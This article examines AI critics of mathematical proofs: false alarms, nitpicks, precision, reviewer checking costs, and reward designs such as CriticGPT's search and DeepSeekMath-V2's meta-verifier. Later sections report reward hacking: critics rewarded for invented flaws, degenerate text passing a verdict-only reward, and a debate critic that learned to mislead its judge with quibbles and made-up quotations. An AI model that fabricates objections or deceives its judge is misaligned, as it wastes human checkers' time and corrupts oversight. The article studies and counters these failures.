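# False alarms, nitpicks and checking costs when AI criticises mathematical proofs

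## What an AI critique of a proof contains and what it costs to check

A mathematical proof derives a statement, step by step, from facts its readers already accept. Mathematicians have long relied on one another to find mistakes in proofs, mainly through refereeing, in which a journal asks an expert to read a paper before publication. Language models now do part of this work. A critic is an AI system that reads a proof or a paper and reports possible problems. Authors run critics on their drafts, conferences have offered them to people submitting papers, and AI developers use them to train models that write proofs.

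AI critics are appealing because people check proofs slowly. Two referees spent a whole summer on Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem, according to *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (Greiffenhagen, 2024), a study that draws on 95 interviews, mostly with journal editors. The amount to read is also growing. The preprint server arXiv received 284,486 new submissions in 2025, 53% more than in 2022, according to *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, 2026), which presents a family of language models and a test of how well models find errors in mathematics papers. But an AI critic's report is a list of claims, and somebody has to find out which of them are true.

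A small example shows what such a list can look like. Infinitely many prime numbers leave remainder 1 when divided by 4 (the first few are 5, 13, 17 and 29), but the following proof of this is flawed.

> Suppose there are only finitely many such primes, q₁, q₂, …, qₖ. Let N = 4q₁q₂⋯qₙ + 1. Since N leaves remainder 1 on division by 4, it has a prime factor r that also leaves remainder 1. None of q₁, …, qₖ divides N. So r is a prime of the required kind that is missing from the list, a contradiction.

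A critic might return four objections:

1. The step from N to r fails. The number 21 leaves remainder 1 on division by 4, but its prime factors, 3 and 7, both leave remainder 3.
2. The product in the definition of N should end in qₖ, not qₙ.
3. The proof does not explain why none of the listed primes divides N.
4. The proof assumes that N is prime, which is false in general: 4 × 5 × 13 + 1 = 261 = 9 × 29.

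An objection is one claimed flaw in a critic's report, and a person must check each one. The objection about 21 identifies a substantive error, meaning a real flaw that needs more than a routine local repair. The construction produces 21 when the list contains only the prime 5, so rewording cannot fix the step. The usual correct proof starts from a different number, (2q₁q₂⋯qₖ)² + 1, and needs a theorem about which primes can divide a square plus one.

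The wrong subscript and the missing explanation are nitpicks, which are true objections too slight to matter for the purpose at hand. The missing explanation is that each listed prime divides N − 1, so it cannot also divide N. The remark about 261 is a false alarm, an objection to a flaw the proof does not have. The arithmetic is correct and 261 is composite, but the proof only needs N to have a prime factor, and every whole number above 1 has one.

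### Where a nitpick ends and a gap begins

The K2 Team draws this line by the correction needed. Its test counts a slip as a typo only if a competent reader could work out the one possible correction from the surrounding text, and the correction changes no argument or claim. The subscript in qₙ meets both conditions. A slip of one character can still be more than a typo. One paper in the team's collection states an error of order h⁴ where its own formula gives h³, and correcting that character weakens the theorem.

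Missing explanations are harder to classify. Mathematicians expect authors to leave out routine steps, since a proof with every detail would be too long to take in. Yet Greiffenhagen points out that it is often unclear which steps are routine, and that the steps an author skips may contain a serious error. The editors' accounts suggest that referees rarely come across a plain mistake. More often they cannot follow a passage and have to work out whether the fault is in the proof or in their own understanding. Brent (2021), in *Some instructive mathematical errors*, counts any gap that needs filling as an error.

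Mathematicians can disagree about whether a proof is valid. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 research mathematicians whether a purported proof in undergraduate calculus was valid, and they disagreed substantially. Those who accepted the proof then saw a reason other mathematicians had given for rejecting it, and most kept their view. But Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, found a strong consensus among 94 mathematicians on typical proofs by standard methods, with disagreement only about a visual argument and a computer-assisted one.

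In *The role of authorial context in mathematicians’ evaluations of proof*, nine mathematicians judged identical arguments differently depending on whether a colleague or an undergraduate had supposedly written them. A colleague may skip a step that a student may have to show, so a critic that isn't told who wrote a proof cannot apply the right standard.

Whether an error is worth reporting also depends on why the proof is being read. A referee who wants to know whether a theorem holds can ignore a wrong subscript, but an author about to submit the paper will want to know about it, because it takes seconds to fix. If a training process rewards a model for every proof that passes the critic, a proof rejected for a misprint scores as badly as one rejected for a false lemma, unless the critic has been told to overlook misprints. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026)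 instructs its checker to report only errors of mathematical substance. It counts unjustified steps among these, so the instruction doesn't settle when a missing explanation is an error.

Some objections fall between nitpick and false alarm. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a guide to using AI agents for research in economic theory, lists mismatched conventions and demands for unnecessary generality among the false positives of its AI verifier. A stricter reader might call the same objections true but trivial. A clearer case comes from *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), in which two experts checked 29 errors that an AI judge had reported in AI-written proofs and confirmed 26. One of the rejected reports complained that a proof had left out the case of a cube. The judge had compared the proof with a longer human one that treats that case, and mistook a legitimate omission for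 a gap.

### Precision, recall and how common errors are

Precision and recall summarise a critic's record. Precision is the share of its objections that identify real errors, and recall is the share of a paper's real errors that it reports. Suppose two critics read a long paper containing ten real errors, and neither reports the same error twice.

| | Cautious critic | Eager critic |
|---|---|---|
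| Objections raised | 8 | 40 |
| Real errors among them | 6 | 9 |
| False alarms | 2 | 31 |
| Real errors missed | 4 | 1 |
| Precision | 6/8 = 0.75 | 9/40 = 0.225 |
| Recall | 6/10 = 0.6 | 9/10 = 0.9 |

The table leaves out nitpicks, but counting them differently can greatly change the measured precision. For the four objections to the proof about primes, precision is 3/4 if every true objection counts as a real error and 1/4 if only substantive errors count. A published precision is therefore hard to interpret without the counting rule.

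Recall is easier to measure than precision, because a researcher can plant errors in a paper and count how many the critic finds. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 of them, the worst 30, and all the systems together 93. Pooling the systems also combines their false alarms, which Litvak did not count, so it is unknown how many more false alarms came with the extra 22 errors. To measure precision, somebody has to judge every objection on its merits. An incomplete list of known errors is not a substitute, because a correct objection may be missing from it.

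Even a measured rate of false alarms can be a misleading guide to the reader's workload. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) tested twelve AI reviewers on 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers, and measured the share of each reviewer's flags on unaltered copies that were clearly false. When they replaced a one-sentence prompt for GPT-5.5 with long structured instructions, its flags on the machine-learning papers fell from 131 to 69, and the clearly false ones fell from 12 to 9. The rate of false flags rose from 9% to 13%, although the reader had fewer of them to dismiss.

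These reviewers were wrong most often about mathematics. Across the stronger systems, 30% of the mathematics flags on astrophysics papers and 67% of those on machine-learning papers were false, compared with 3% of flags about general issues such as internal contradictions. A computer-algebra module from the team's own AI reviewer judged the mathematics flags, and no person rechecked its verdicts, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

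Precision also depends on how common errors are in the proofs the critic reads. For example, a critic might read 1,000 proofs and reject 90% of the flawed ones and 10% of the sound ones.

| | Half the proofs are flawed | One in twenty is flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed proofs rejected | 450 of 500 | 45 of 50 |
| Sound proofs rejected | 50 of 500 | 95 of 950 |
| Share of rejections that are right | 450/500 = 90% | 45/140 ≈ 32% |

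The critic behaves the same way in both columns. The right-hand column has so many sound proofs that false alarms on a tenth of them outnumber correct alarms on nearly all the flawed ones. A critic's precision can therefore fall just because authors send it better proofs, and precision measured on a test set full of errors will not carry over to a journal's ordinary submissions.

Nobody knows which column is closer to published mathematics. Greiffenhagen repeats an old remark by an editor of *Mathematical Reviews*, made partly in jest, that half of all printed mathematics papers are flawed. Even if the editor was right, the share of individual steps that are wrong is much lower, and that is the share that matters for a critic that checks each step. In a paper of 200 steps with one wrong, a critic that catches 90% of wrong steps and objects to 1% of sound ones will report, on average, 0.9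 real errors and about two false alarms, for a precision of 31%.

### The price of a confirmed error

Let t be the time a reader needs to confirm a real objection, f the time to dismiss a false one, and p the critic's precision. Out of many objections a share p is real and a share 1 − p is false, so the reader meets (1 − p)/p false alarms for every real error. A confirmed error therefore costs, on average,

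t + f(1 − p)/p.

Suppose that checking an objection takes 20 minutes, whether it is right or a false alarm. At a precision of 0.8, there is one false alarm for every four real errors, so the reader spends an average of 20 + 5 = 25 minutes per real error. At 0.05, there are 19 false alarms for every real error, and the time rises to 20 + 380 = 400 minutes, nearly seven hours. The formula assumes that the reader checks every objection and always judges it correctly. It also leaves out nitpicks, which take more time to read.

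Twenty minutes is a guess, but it has some basis. In *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, Weber (2008) watched eight mathematicians judge four short arguments for the statement that if 3 divides n², then 3 divides n. They needed between 5 and 20 minutes for all four. When the arguments were at the level of an advanced undergraduate course, five of the eight got through only two in the 45 minutes available. These mathematicians were judging whole arguments and thinking aloud, which is a different task from checking a single objection, but research papers are also much harder than Weber's material.

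The formula gives an average, which understates how long it takes to find each additional error with an eager critic. At 20 minutes an objection, checking the cautious critic's list in the table above takes 160 minutes and finds six errors, or about 27 minutes each. Checking the eager critic's list takes 800 minutes and finds nine errors, or about 89 minutes each. If the eager critic's list includes everything on the cautious one's, its 32 additional objections take 640 minutes to check and yield three more errors, or about 213 minutes each. This last figure is the one to use when deciding whether to have a critic raise more objections.

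Precision as low as 0.05 has occurred in practice, though for reports about computer code rather than proofs. From 2019 until at least mid-2025, the maintainers of curl, a widely used open-source program for transferring data, paid rewards for reports of security flaws. In July 2025 Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that about 5% of that year's reports had been genuine. He estimated that a report occupied three or four people for half an hour to three hours each. That is 1.5 to 12 hours of labour per report, or 30 to 240 hours per genuine flaw. Stenberg put obvious AI output at only about a fifth of submissions and complained of bad human reports as well. Since spring 2026 curl has received almost no invented reports, but its maintainers now struggle with a large volume of mostly accurate ones.

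Readers need not check everything, of course. Let B be the value of repairing the error, expressed as the number of minutes the reader would give for it, and let c be the chance that one particular objection is real. Checking gains B − t with chance c and loses f with chance 1 − c. The expected gain, c(B − t) − (1 − c)f, is positive when

c > f/(B − t + f),

provided that B is larger than t. With t and f at 20 minutes and a repair worth 400 minutes, the threshold is 0.05. A reader with those values would just break even on a critic of precision 0.05, as one would expect, since the condition is the cost formula rearranged. If the repair is worth only 40 minutes, the threshold rises to 0.5. And if it is worth less than the time needed to confirm the objection, then even a certainty is not worth pursuing, which is the position of a nitpick in a passage that takes long to understand.

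B varies greatly between readers. An author about to announce a theorem may consider finding a fatal error worth months of work. Someone reading the same paper for a single lemma gains little from an objection to the other sections. The threshold also applies to single objections, while precision describes the whole list. To choose which objections to check, a reader needs some sign of which are more likely to be correct, such as a stated confidence that tracks how often the critic is right.

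### Why a false alarm can be slow to dismiss

So far t and f have been equal, but f is likely to be larger in many cases. A step in a proof usually makes a general claim, for instance about every number of a certain form. A single exception disproves such a claim, and anyone can verify that 21 is 3 × 7. To dismiss an objection to the step, the reader has to be sure that there are no exceptions, which means understanding why the step holds. To dismiss the remark about 261, the reader can't just check the multiplication, but must go back to the proof and make sure that nothing in it depends on N being prime.

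Brent describes a research-level error that was quick to confirm. A 2021 preprint claimed to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the zeros of a family of functions connected with prime numbers. The proof relied on an identity from an earlier paper, and Brent evaluated both sides of it at one point. The left side came to 1.2158542 and the right side to 1.2230397, so the identity was false and the proof failed. In another refutation, which needs no computer, Brent expands both sides as series and compares the coefficients for the number 30, which are −2 on the left and 0 on the right.

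The asymmetry does not hold, however, for the many objections that offer no counterexample and only allege that a step lacks a justification. A one-line justification is enough to dismiss such an objection, as with the primes that divide N − 1. Confirming the objection is slow, because the reader must be satisfied that no easy justification exists. When the referee Nick Katz found a gap in Wiles's first proof of Fermat's last theorem, Wiles spent months trying to close it, first alone and then with Richard Taylor. He was close to giving up in September 1994 before he found a way to repair the proof. Some objections are never settled. Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix argued that Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the *abc* conjecture, a statement about the prime factors of a, b and a + b, has a problem that no small change can fix. Mochizuki maintained that the proof is correct, and Brent,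 writing in 2021, called its status unclear.

No timed comparison for proofs supports the claim that false alarms take longer to check. Weber's timings pool sound and flawed arguments, and *Theorist Toolbox* says that its author did not measure the sorting of true findings from false ones. The claim rests on the logical argument and an anecdote from software. In early 2024 Stenberg described, in *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*, a well-written report of a nonexistent buffer overflow (an error in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it) in curl. Within nineteen minutes of the first acknowledgement, Stenberg had read the code three times in search of the overflow. It took repeated questions to the sender, and most of the day, before Stenberg closed the case.

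According to the same post, curl had by then received 415 reports and confirmed 64 of them as security problems, a precision of about 0.15, or five and a half rejected reports for each confirmed one. Yet Stenberg writes that the rubbish had never been much of a problem, because it had been quick to recognise and discard. In other words, f, the time taken to dismiss a false report, was small. Fluent AI-written reports raised f, and they did so before precision fell to 0.05. Slower dismissal adds the most checking time when precision is already low. If f rises from 20 minutes to 60, the checking time per confirmed error rises from 25 minutes to 35 at precision 0.8, but from 400 minutes to 1,160 at precision 0.05.

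### How the burden moves to the reader

A human referee who writes that a step fails has normally spent some time on it, so the referee shares the work with whoever checks the objection. With an AI critic, nearly all of that work falls to the checker. The critic in *To Err Is Human* (2025), a study of mistakes in published AI papers, costs less than half a dollar per paper. In a validation sample of 60 papers, it flagged 316 potential mistakes, of which human experts confirmed 263, a good precision of about 0.83. But that is more than five flags per paper, and at the 20 minutes per flag assumed above, a person would need about an hour and three quarters to check each paper. The experts also disagreed about which mistakes were substantive, so checking did not always give a clear answer.

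People who run an AI critic and send its output to others have little reason to hold back, because each objection may catch another error and the recipient has to check the false alarms. Curl's reward scheme strengthened this incentive by paying for genuine reports and charging nothing for false ones. Stenberg considered a fee that the project would refund for a proper report, but thought it rather hostile for a project that wants to be open to everyone. The other option was to end the rewards, which risked losing skilled researchers too.

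In mathematics, the work of checking a critique tends to fall on the author. Nearly all of Greiffenhagen's interviewees hold authors primarily responsible for the correctness of their papers, and when a referee reports a gap, the author tries to fill it. A referee who passes on a critic's list without sifting it therefore passes on the checking too, and the author may have to write a reply to each false alarm. The incentives are better when the same person runs the critic and reads its output. *Theorist Toolbox* describes such an arrangement, in which the researcher treats every finding of the AI verifier as a lead to follow up and loses working time on each false one.

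## Training a critic not to invent flaws: CriticGPT and DeepSeekMath-V2

A developer can try to train the critic itself to raise fewer false alarms. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many answers, some procedure gives each one a numerical reward, and training makes answers like the highly rewarded ones more frequent. If the reward depends only on how many errors the critic catches, the critic does best by objecting to everything.

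OpenAI measured this trade-off early with CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family trained to criticise computer code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) rated the errors a critique caught separately from its nitpicks and false alarms, so they could see how one changed with the other. The model is old by the standards of late 2026, and a bug in a program differs from a gap in a proof.

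OpenAI began by creating errors whose location it knew. A contractor inserted a subtle bug into code that ChatGPT had written, then described the bug as a reviewer would. To keep the bugs hard, OpenAI asked contractors to check that an existing critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts. The contractor who had inserted the bug then compared several critiques of the altered code and rated each from 1 to 7 on separate questions. These covered whether the critique included the inserted bug, whether it missed any clear and severe problem (the comprehensiveness rating), whether it contained at least one nitpick, and whether it contained at least one fake problem.

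The contractors also gave each critique an overall rating, with instructions to favour accurate, comprehensive and concise critiques without nitpicks. A second model, the reward model, learned to predict these ratings, and its predictions served as the reward for CriticGPT. A false alarm therefore lowered the reward only to the extent that contractors recognised false alarms of that kind. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that contractors may struggle to check obscure claims. The contractors agreed with one another more often about whether a critique contained the inserted bug than about whether it contained nitpicks.

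Critiques that made more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, but also to contain nitpicks and invented bugs. Models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones. This pattern is partly a result of the scoring, because raters marked whether a critique contained at least one fake problem. If each objection has an independent 10% chance of being false, a critique with two objections has a 19% chance of containing a false one, and a critique with eight has a 57% chance, although the precision is the same.

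Reinforcement learning alone made CriticGPT more cautious. It was more precise than ChatGPT on bugs that people had found in ChatGPT's code during ordinary work, but it could be less comprehensive. OpenAI then recovered some of the lost comprehensiveness with a search that runs each time the critic is used.

### Choosing how many passages to criticise

A CriticGPT critique consists of quoted passages from the code, each followed by a comment. The search, called Force Sampling Beam Search, builds many such critiques and picks one:

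1. The program makes the critic start by quoting a passage, and samples four different continuations.
2. The reward model scores the four critiques, and the program keeps the best two.
3. The program makes the critic quote and criticise a further passage in each of the two, again with four continuations apiece, and keeps the best two of the resulting eight. It runs this step three times.
4. From all 28 critiques (four from the first round and eight from each later one), the program selects the one with the highest value of

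reward-model score + w × number of passages criticised.

The weight w sets how much of the reward model's score the program trades for one more criticised passage. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the search has produced three critiques.

| | Reward-model score | Passages | Total at w = 0.1 | Total at w = 0.2 | Total at w = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short critique | 1.0 | 2 | **1.2** | 1.4 | 1.6 |
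| Medium critique | 0.7 | 4 | 1.1 | **1.5** | 1.9 |
| Long critique | 0.0 | 7 | 0.7 | 1.4 | **2.1** |

Raising the weight changes the selection from the short critique to the long one. McAleese and colleagues tried four weights, which produced critiques averaging two, three, four and five passages. As the weight rose, the critiques became more comprehensive but also contained more spurious claims. A developer can change this balance by adjusting the weight, without retraining the critic.

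McAleese and colleagues did not know which weight would be best for their own purpose, improving the human ratings that train ChatGPT. The weight trades passages against reward-model points, not against checking time, so a developer who wants to save readers' time still has to measure how long readers spend checking at each setting. The search also preserves the reward model's mistakes, because a false alarm that the reward model scores highly survives every round. Nor could the search replace the training, since applying it to ordinary ChatGPT improved comprehensiveness but did not reach high precision.

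### What people added to the critic

OpenAI also gave contractors CriticGPT's comments as a first draft for their critiques. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, and the median critique took them about fifty minutes. They often kept comments unchanged or deleted them, but less often added their own.

On the bugs that people had found in ordinary work, these teams wrote more comprehensive critiques than contractors working alone. The teams' critiques were no more comprehensive than those CriticGPT wrote alone, but they contained fewer nitpicks and invented bugs. Contractors working alone produced the fewest, so the experienced programmers on the teams left in some of the critic's spurious claims even though they were free to delete them. Other contractors, who did not know who had written each critique, preferred CriticGPT's critiques to purely human ones in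 62.8% of comparisons and preferred the teams' critiques to purely human ones in 60.4%. The uncertainty ranges of the two figures overlap, so there is no sign that raters valued the teams' smaller number of false alarms.

A further experiment gives a rough idea of the critic's precision where errors are rarer. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT, without the search, on ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of them not about code. A second rater read the answer and the critique whenever the critic reported a problem. In 24% of these cases, the rater confirmed a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters without a critique lowered the ratings of such answers that much only 6% of the time. The critic made serious errors much easier to find, but about three in four of its reports did not lead to a substantial downgrade.

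An early critic did not significantly help contractors who had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a difficult programming problem was correct. McAleese and colleagues suspect this was because they had sampled many solutions to find convincing wrong ones, but only one critique per solution.

### A reward that pays for invented flaws

OpenAI needed people to rate individual critiques. The Chinese company DeepSeek started with a simpler signal, scores for whole proofs, when it trained DeepSeekMath-V2, a model that writes and checks proofs. For *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof scores 1, one with sound overall logic but minor errors or omitted details scores 0.5, and one with a fatal error or critical gap scores 0.

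They then trained a critic, which they call a verifier, to list a proof's issues and give it a score on the same scale. If s is the expert's score and s′ the verifier's, the reward is

R = R_format × R_score, where R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|.

R_format is 1 if the verifier's answer has the required layout and 0 otherwise. If the expert scored a proof 0, the verifier gets a reward of 0.5 for scoring it 0.5 and a reward of 1 for scoring it 0.

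No term in this formula depends on the issues the verifier lists. If a proof is fatally flawed, a verifier can describe a flaw that doesn't exist, give the proof 0, and earn full reward. Training then makes such critiques more frequent. The same critique of a sound proof earns nothing, so the reward discourages false alarms only when they lead to a wrong score.

AI critics often reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models 888 AI-written proofs whose errors experts had already identified. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 73.3% of the flawed proofs but gave reasons matching the experts' for only 55.1% of all flawed proofs, so about a quarter of its correct rejections rested on an incorrect or incomplete account of the error. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected only 37.9% of the flawed proofs, and about 8% of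 those rejections had the same problem. These shares include both invented flaws and explanations that missed the decisive flaw. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) reports that models looking for security flaws in code made reasoning errors about as often when their verdicts were right as when they were wrong.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) encountered a cruder form of the problem in *ProofVerifier*, where the reward also depended only on a final verdict, valid or invalid. Even a random guesser gets this right half the time, so text with repeated phrases or abrupt, unsupported conclusions often earned reward, and training reinforced it. In the failed training runs they inspected, severe degradation often followed within 5 to 10 steps of the first visible symptoms. They added a model that cancels the reward for such text. But it checks only for surface anomalies, not the mathematics,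 so a fluent description of a nonexistent flaw can still pass.

### The meta-verifier

Shao and colleagues closed the gap in their reward with a second critic, the meta-verifier, which reads the problem, the proof and the verifier's critique. It checks whether the reported issues exist and whether they justify the score. Mathematicians rated a set of critiques as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the meta-verifier was rewarded in training for matching their ratings.

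Its instructions define the scale. A critique gets 0 if every defect it reports is unfounded, and 0.5 if some are unfounded and others real. If all the reported defects are real, or the critique reports none, it gets 1, unless it is inaccurately worded or its score does not fit its findings, which reduces the rating to 0.5. The verifier's new reward is

R = R_format × R_score × R_meta,

where R_meta is the meta-verifier's rating. Because the terms are multiplied, a right score no longer earns anything if all the reasons for it are false.

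The flawed proof about primes in the previous section shows the difference. Its central step fails, so suppose an expert scores it 0. The table gives the rewards for five possible critiques, assuming each has the right layout and the meta-verifier makes no mistakes.

| Objections in the critique | Score s′ | R_score (old reward) | R_meta | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The step from N to r fails, as 21 shows | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
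| N need not be prime, as 261 shows (false alarm) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both of the above | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The subscript in qₙ is wrong (nitpick) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Under the old reward, the false alarm about 261 scores as well as the real counterexample. The new reward distinguishes them, but only coarsely. A critique with one real flaw and ten invented ones would get the same 0.5 as the critique with one of each, so false alarms after the first don't lower the reward. Once a verifier has found the decisive flaw and given the right score, another objection cannot raise its reward and may halve it. That suits a verifier meant to score proofs, but an author who wants a list of everything wrong with a draft would prefer a reward that also rises with the second and third real error.

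The formula also shows when inventing a flaw remains profitable. Suppose that the verifier has found nothing wrong with a proof, that a share q of similar proofs is flawed, and that experts score every proof either 0 or 1. Calling the proof sound earns 1 − q on average. Inventing a flaw and giving the proof 0 earns q under the old reward, which is better whenever more than half of such proofs are flawed. Under the new reward it earns qe, where e is the chance that the meta-verifier accepts the invention with a rating of 1, so it is better only if

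q > 1/(1 + e).

If the meta-verifier accepts one invention in ten, q must exceed about 0.91. If it accepts half of them, 0.67 is enough.

The verifier can sometimes earn more by reporting a nitpick. If the proof contains a real but minor slip, the verifier can report it, give the proof 0.5, and earn 0.5 whichever way the expert scored it. Calling the proof sound earns less than that when q is above one half, and inventing a flaw earns more only if the meta-verifier accepts over half of such inventions. Kong and colleagues note that AI-written proofs often contain minor slips before the more substantive failure, so the verifier should often have one to report. The meta-verifier thus removes much of the incentive to raise false alarms but leaves an incentive to report nitpicks.

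### How much the critiques improved

The average rating of the verifier's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs set aside for validation, while the accuracy of its scores stayed the same. A critique that falls short gets either 0.5 or 0, so between 15% and 30% of critiques had some fault before the rise, and between 4% and 8% after it. These are percentages of all critiques, including those that report no issues, rather than of individual objections, so they cannot be converted into precision.

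The meta-verifier gave these ratings after the verifier had trained on its feedback, so some of the rise may come from critiques that the meta-verifier accepts but a mathematician would not. New expert ratings would be better evidence.

Kong and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward more directly, starting from the same 35-billion-parameter model. Their meta-verifier has an easier task, because it compares each critique with an expert's notes on the proof, and it agreed with human assessments 96.7% of the time. A verifier rewarded only for its verdict rejected 67.3% of flawed proofs, while one also rewarded for its reasons rejected 72.1%. Rewarding reasons thus improved the verdicts too, unlike at DeepSeek, though with 94 test proofs the difference is a handful of proofs at most.

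Training with either reward made the model reject more sound proofs. It accepted 76.1% of them before training, 65.5% after training with the verdict reward, and 66.1% with the reward for reasons. Adding more expert-annotated proofs, most of them flawed, lowered acceptance to 56.8%. Kong and colleagues reversed the decline by adding about 1,200 repaired proofs to the training data, which raised acceptance to 81.4%. Training mostly on flawed proofs biases a critic towards finding flaws, and in this experiment the supply of sound proofs affected false rejections more than the form of the reward did.

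DeepSeek used its verifier to train the model that writes proofs. Shao and colleagues found that when a model wrote a proof and then assessed it, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore required an assessment after each proof and based 76% of the reward on the proof's score and 24% on the quality of the assessment, judging both the score the model gave itself and its reasons. A model that writes a proof scoring zero but correctly identifies the flaw gets a reward of 0.24, while one that calls the same proof perfect gets nothing. DeepSeek soon reused these techniques in a general-purpose model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which reached the gold-medal threshold at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, according to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025).

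### From human labels to automatic ones

As the writing model improved, its errors became harder to find, and expert scores for new proofs took longer to obtain. Shao and colleagues replaced these scores with labels produced by running the verifier and meta-verifier repeatedly. For each new proof, the verifier writes n independent critiques. If a critique reports an issue, the meta-verifier assesses that critique m times, and it counts as valid if a majority of the assessments confirm it. If at least k of the critiques that gave the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score as its label. If no critique contains a confirmed issue, the label is 1. The program discards the remaining proofs or passes them to an expert.

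Suppose three of eight critiques give a proof 0, two give it 0.5 and three give it 1, and the meta-verifier confirms two of the three critiques that gave 0. The proof gets the label 0 if k = 2, but if k = 3 it goes to an expert or is dropped from the data, because the meta-verifier confirmed some issues but fewer than three of the lowest-scoring critiques. A higher k protects sound proofs from false alarms that the meta-verifier accepts, but leaves more proofs unlabelled.

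This procedure replaced human labels completely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues write that its labels agreed well with expert judgments in quality checks, but they don't report a figure for the agreement.

### Is a reported flaw easier to check than to find?

The procedure relies on the claim that checking a reported issue is easier than finding one. The obvious argument for this is that the checker knows where to look. DeepSeek instructs its meta-verifier to examine only the reported defects, not to solve the problem or judge the whole proof. A counterexample such as 21 is then quick to check, but checking an allegedly missing justification can still take as much mathematics as judging the step unaided.

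Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested the claim on 32 graduates who answered multiple-choice exam questions. Some answered directly, others after reading two people's answers, and others after reading two answers and two critiques of them. In school mathematics, accuracy was 66% for direct answers, 83% with others' answers to read, and 91% with critiques as well. Some of this gain comes from pooling several people's work, but a majority vote among five direct answers, which takes about the same total effort, reached only 82%. The time per question did not fall in mathematics. It was 14.6 minutes both for direct answers and with others' answers to read, and 15.5 with critiques as well. In Chinese reading comprehension, it fell from 17.8 minutes to 10.3. The experiment supports the claim as far as accuracy goes, but choosing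 among answers is a different task from deciding whether an objection to a proof is real.

AI models gained much less. In the same study, most of the models tested struggled to improve on their first answers by criticising them, or by criticising the critiques. Qwen2.5 14B, a small model by current standards, chose correctly between a right and a wrong answer 55.5% of the time when it read only the answers, and 55.7% of the time when it also read critiques of them.

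*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) suggests that a critique helps an AI judge only when the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treats the critic's position as a claim to verify. On programming and abstract-reasoning tasks, a critic improved a weaker judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models, all of which met both conditions. A judge that only summarised the critique gained nothing.

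### When the critic learns what its judge will accept

A critic can be rewarded for a judge's mistakes if checking is hard for the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google DeepMind model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions. A weaker model, kept fixed during training, judged whether each final answer was right. The solver's reward was the share of the judge's eight votes in its favour, and the critic received the rest. When a solution was correct, the critic could earn a reward only by misleading the judge.

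The critic was prompted to confirm correct solutions, which it often did early in training but rarely did by the end. It learned to point out steps that the solver had skipped, but also to quibble over the wording of problems, such as whether a number should be real or complex. These quibbles seldom won a majority of the votes but sometimes won a few, which earned the critic some reward. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by removing its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words, the critic turned to outright false alarms, routinely making up quotations from the solution or claiming that the solver had misread the problem.

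The critic still helped train the solver. With the unweakened judge, the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic, and did not collapse with further training. Critiques had to be limited to at most 150 words, because in early trials without a limit the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. A critic can therefore improve another model's training even if its objections would waste a human reader's time.

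Kenton and colleagues also trained critics with access to the right answers. A critic trained to classify solutions as right or wrong learned to do so accurately, but one trained to convince the judge of the truth improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was hard to sway or inconsistent. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was right. Since an answer can be right even when the reasoning contains a real flaw, the judge might have to solve the problem itself. DeepSeek's meta-verifier has to decide whether the flaw exists, which is easier. DeepSeek's verifier must also match a score that does not depend on persuasion, at least while experts supply the scores.

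### When both models make the same mistake

The verifier and the meta-verifier can also make the same mistake without any incentive to deceive. Suppose neither recognises a theorem that justifies a step in a sound proof. The verifier objects to the step, the meta-verifier confirms the objection, and the false alarm earns full reward. Automatic labelling then gives the proof a low score, and the next verifier trains on that score.

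If both overlook a real flaw, the meta-verifier has nothing to examine. Its instructions are to rate a critique that reports no defects as reasonable, even if the proof contains obvious errors. During training on expert scores, the score reward corrects this (see the last row of the rewards table above). Automatic labelling has no expert score, so if every critique misses a flaw, the proof is labelled 1.

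Repeating a critique helps only to the extent that the critiques' mistakes are independent. If each of eight critiques has a 70% chance of missing a flaw, independently of the others, all eight miss it about 6% of the time. If the model lacks the idea needed to see the flaw, all eight miss it every time. Wen and colleagues found something close to the second case when they gave Qwen2.5 14B two wrong answers. The model recovered the right answer in 1.1% of cases, and in 1.6% when it also read critiques of them.

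DeepSeek's design makes shared mistakes more likely than using unrelated models would. After the second stage of training, a single model could act as both verifier and meta-verifier, and in the final experiments one model both wrote and checked the proofs. *QED* (2026), which describes a system that writes proofs for open problems, reports that a model often missed subtle flaws in its own proofs even when it checked them in a separate call, so the system's developers moved to a more independent verifier.

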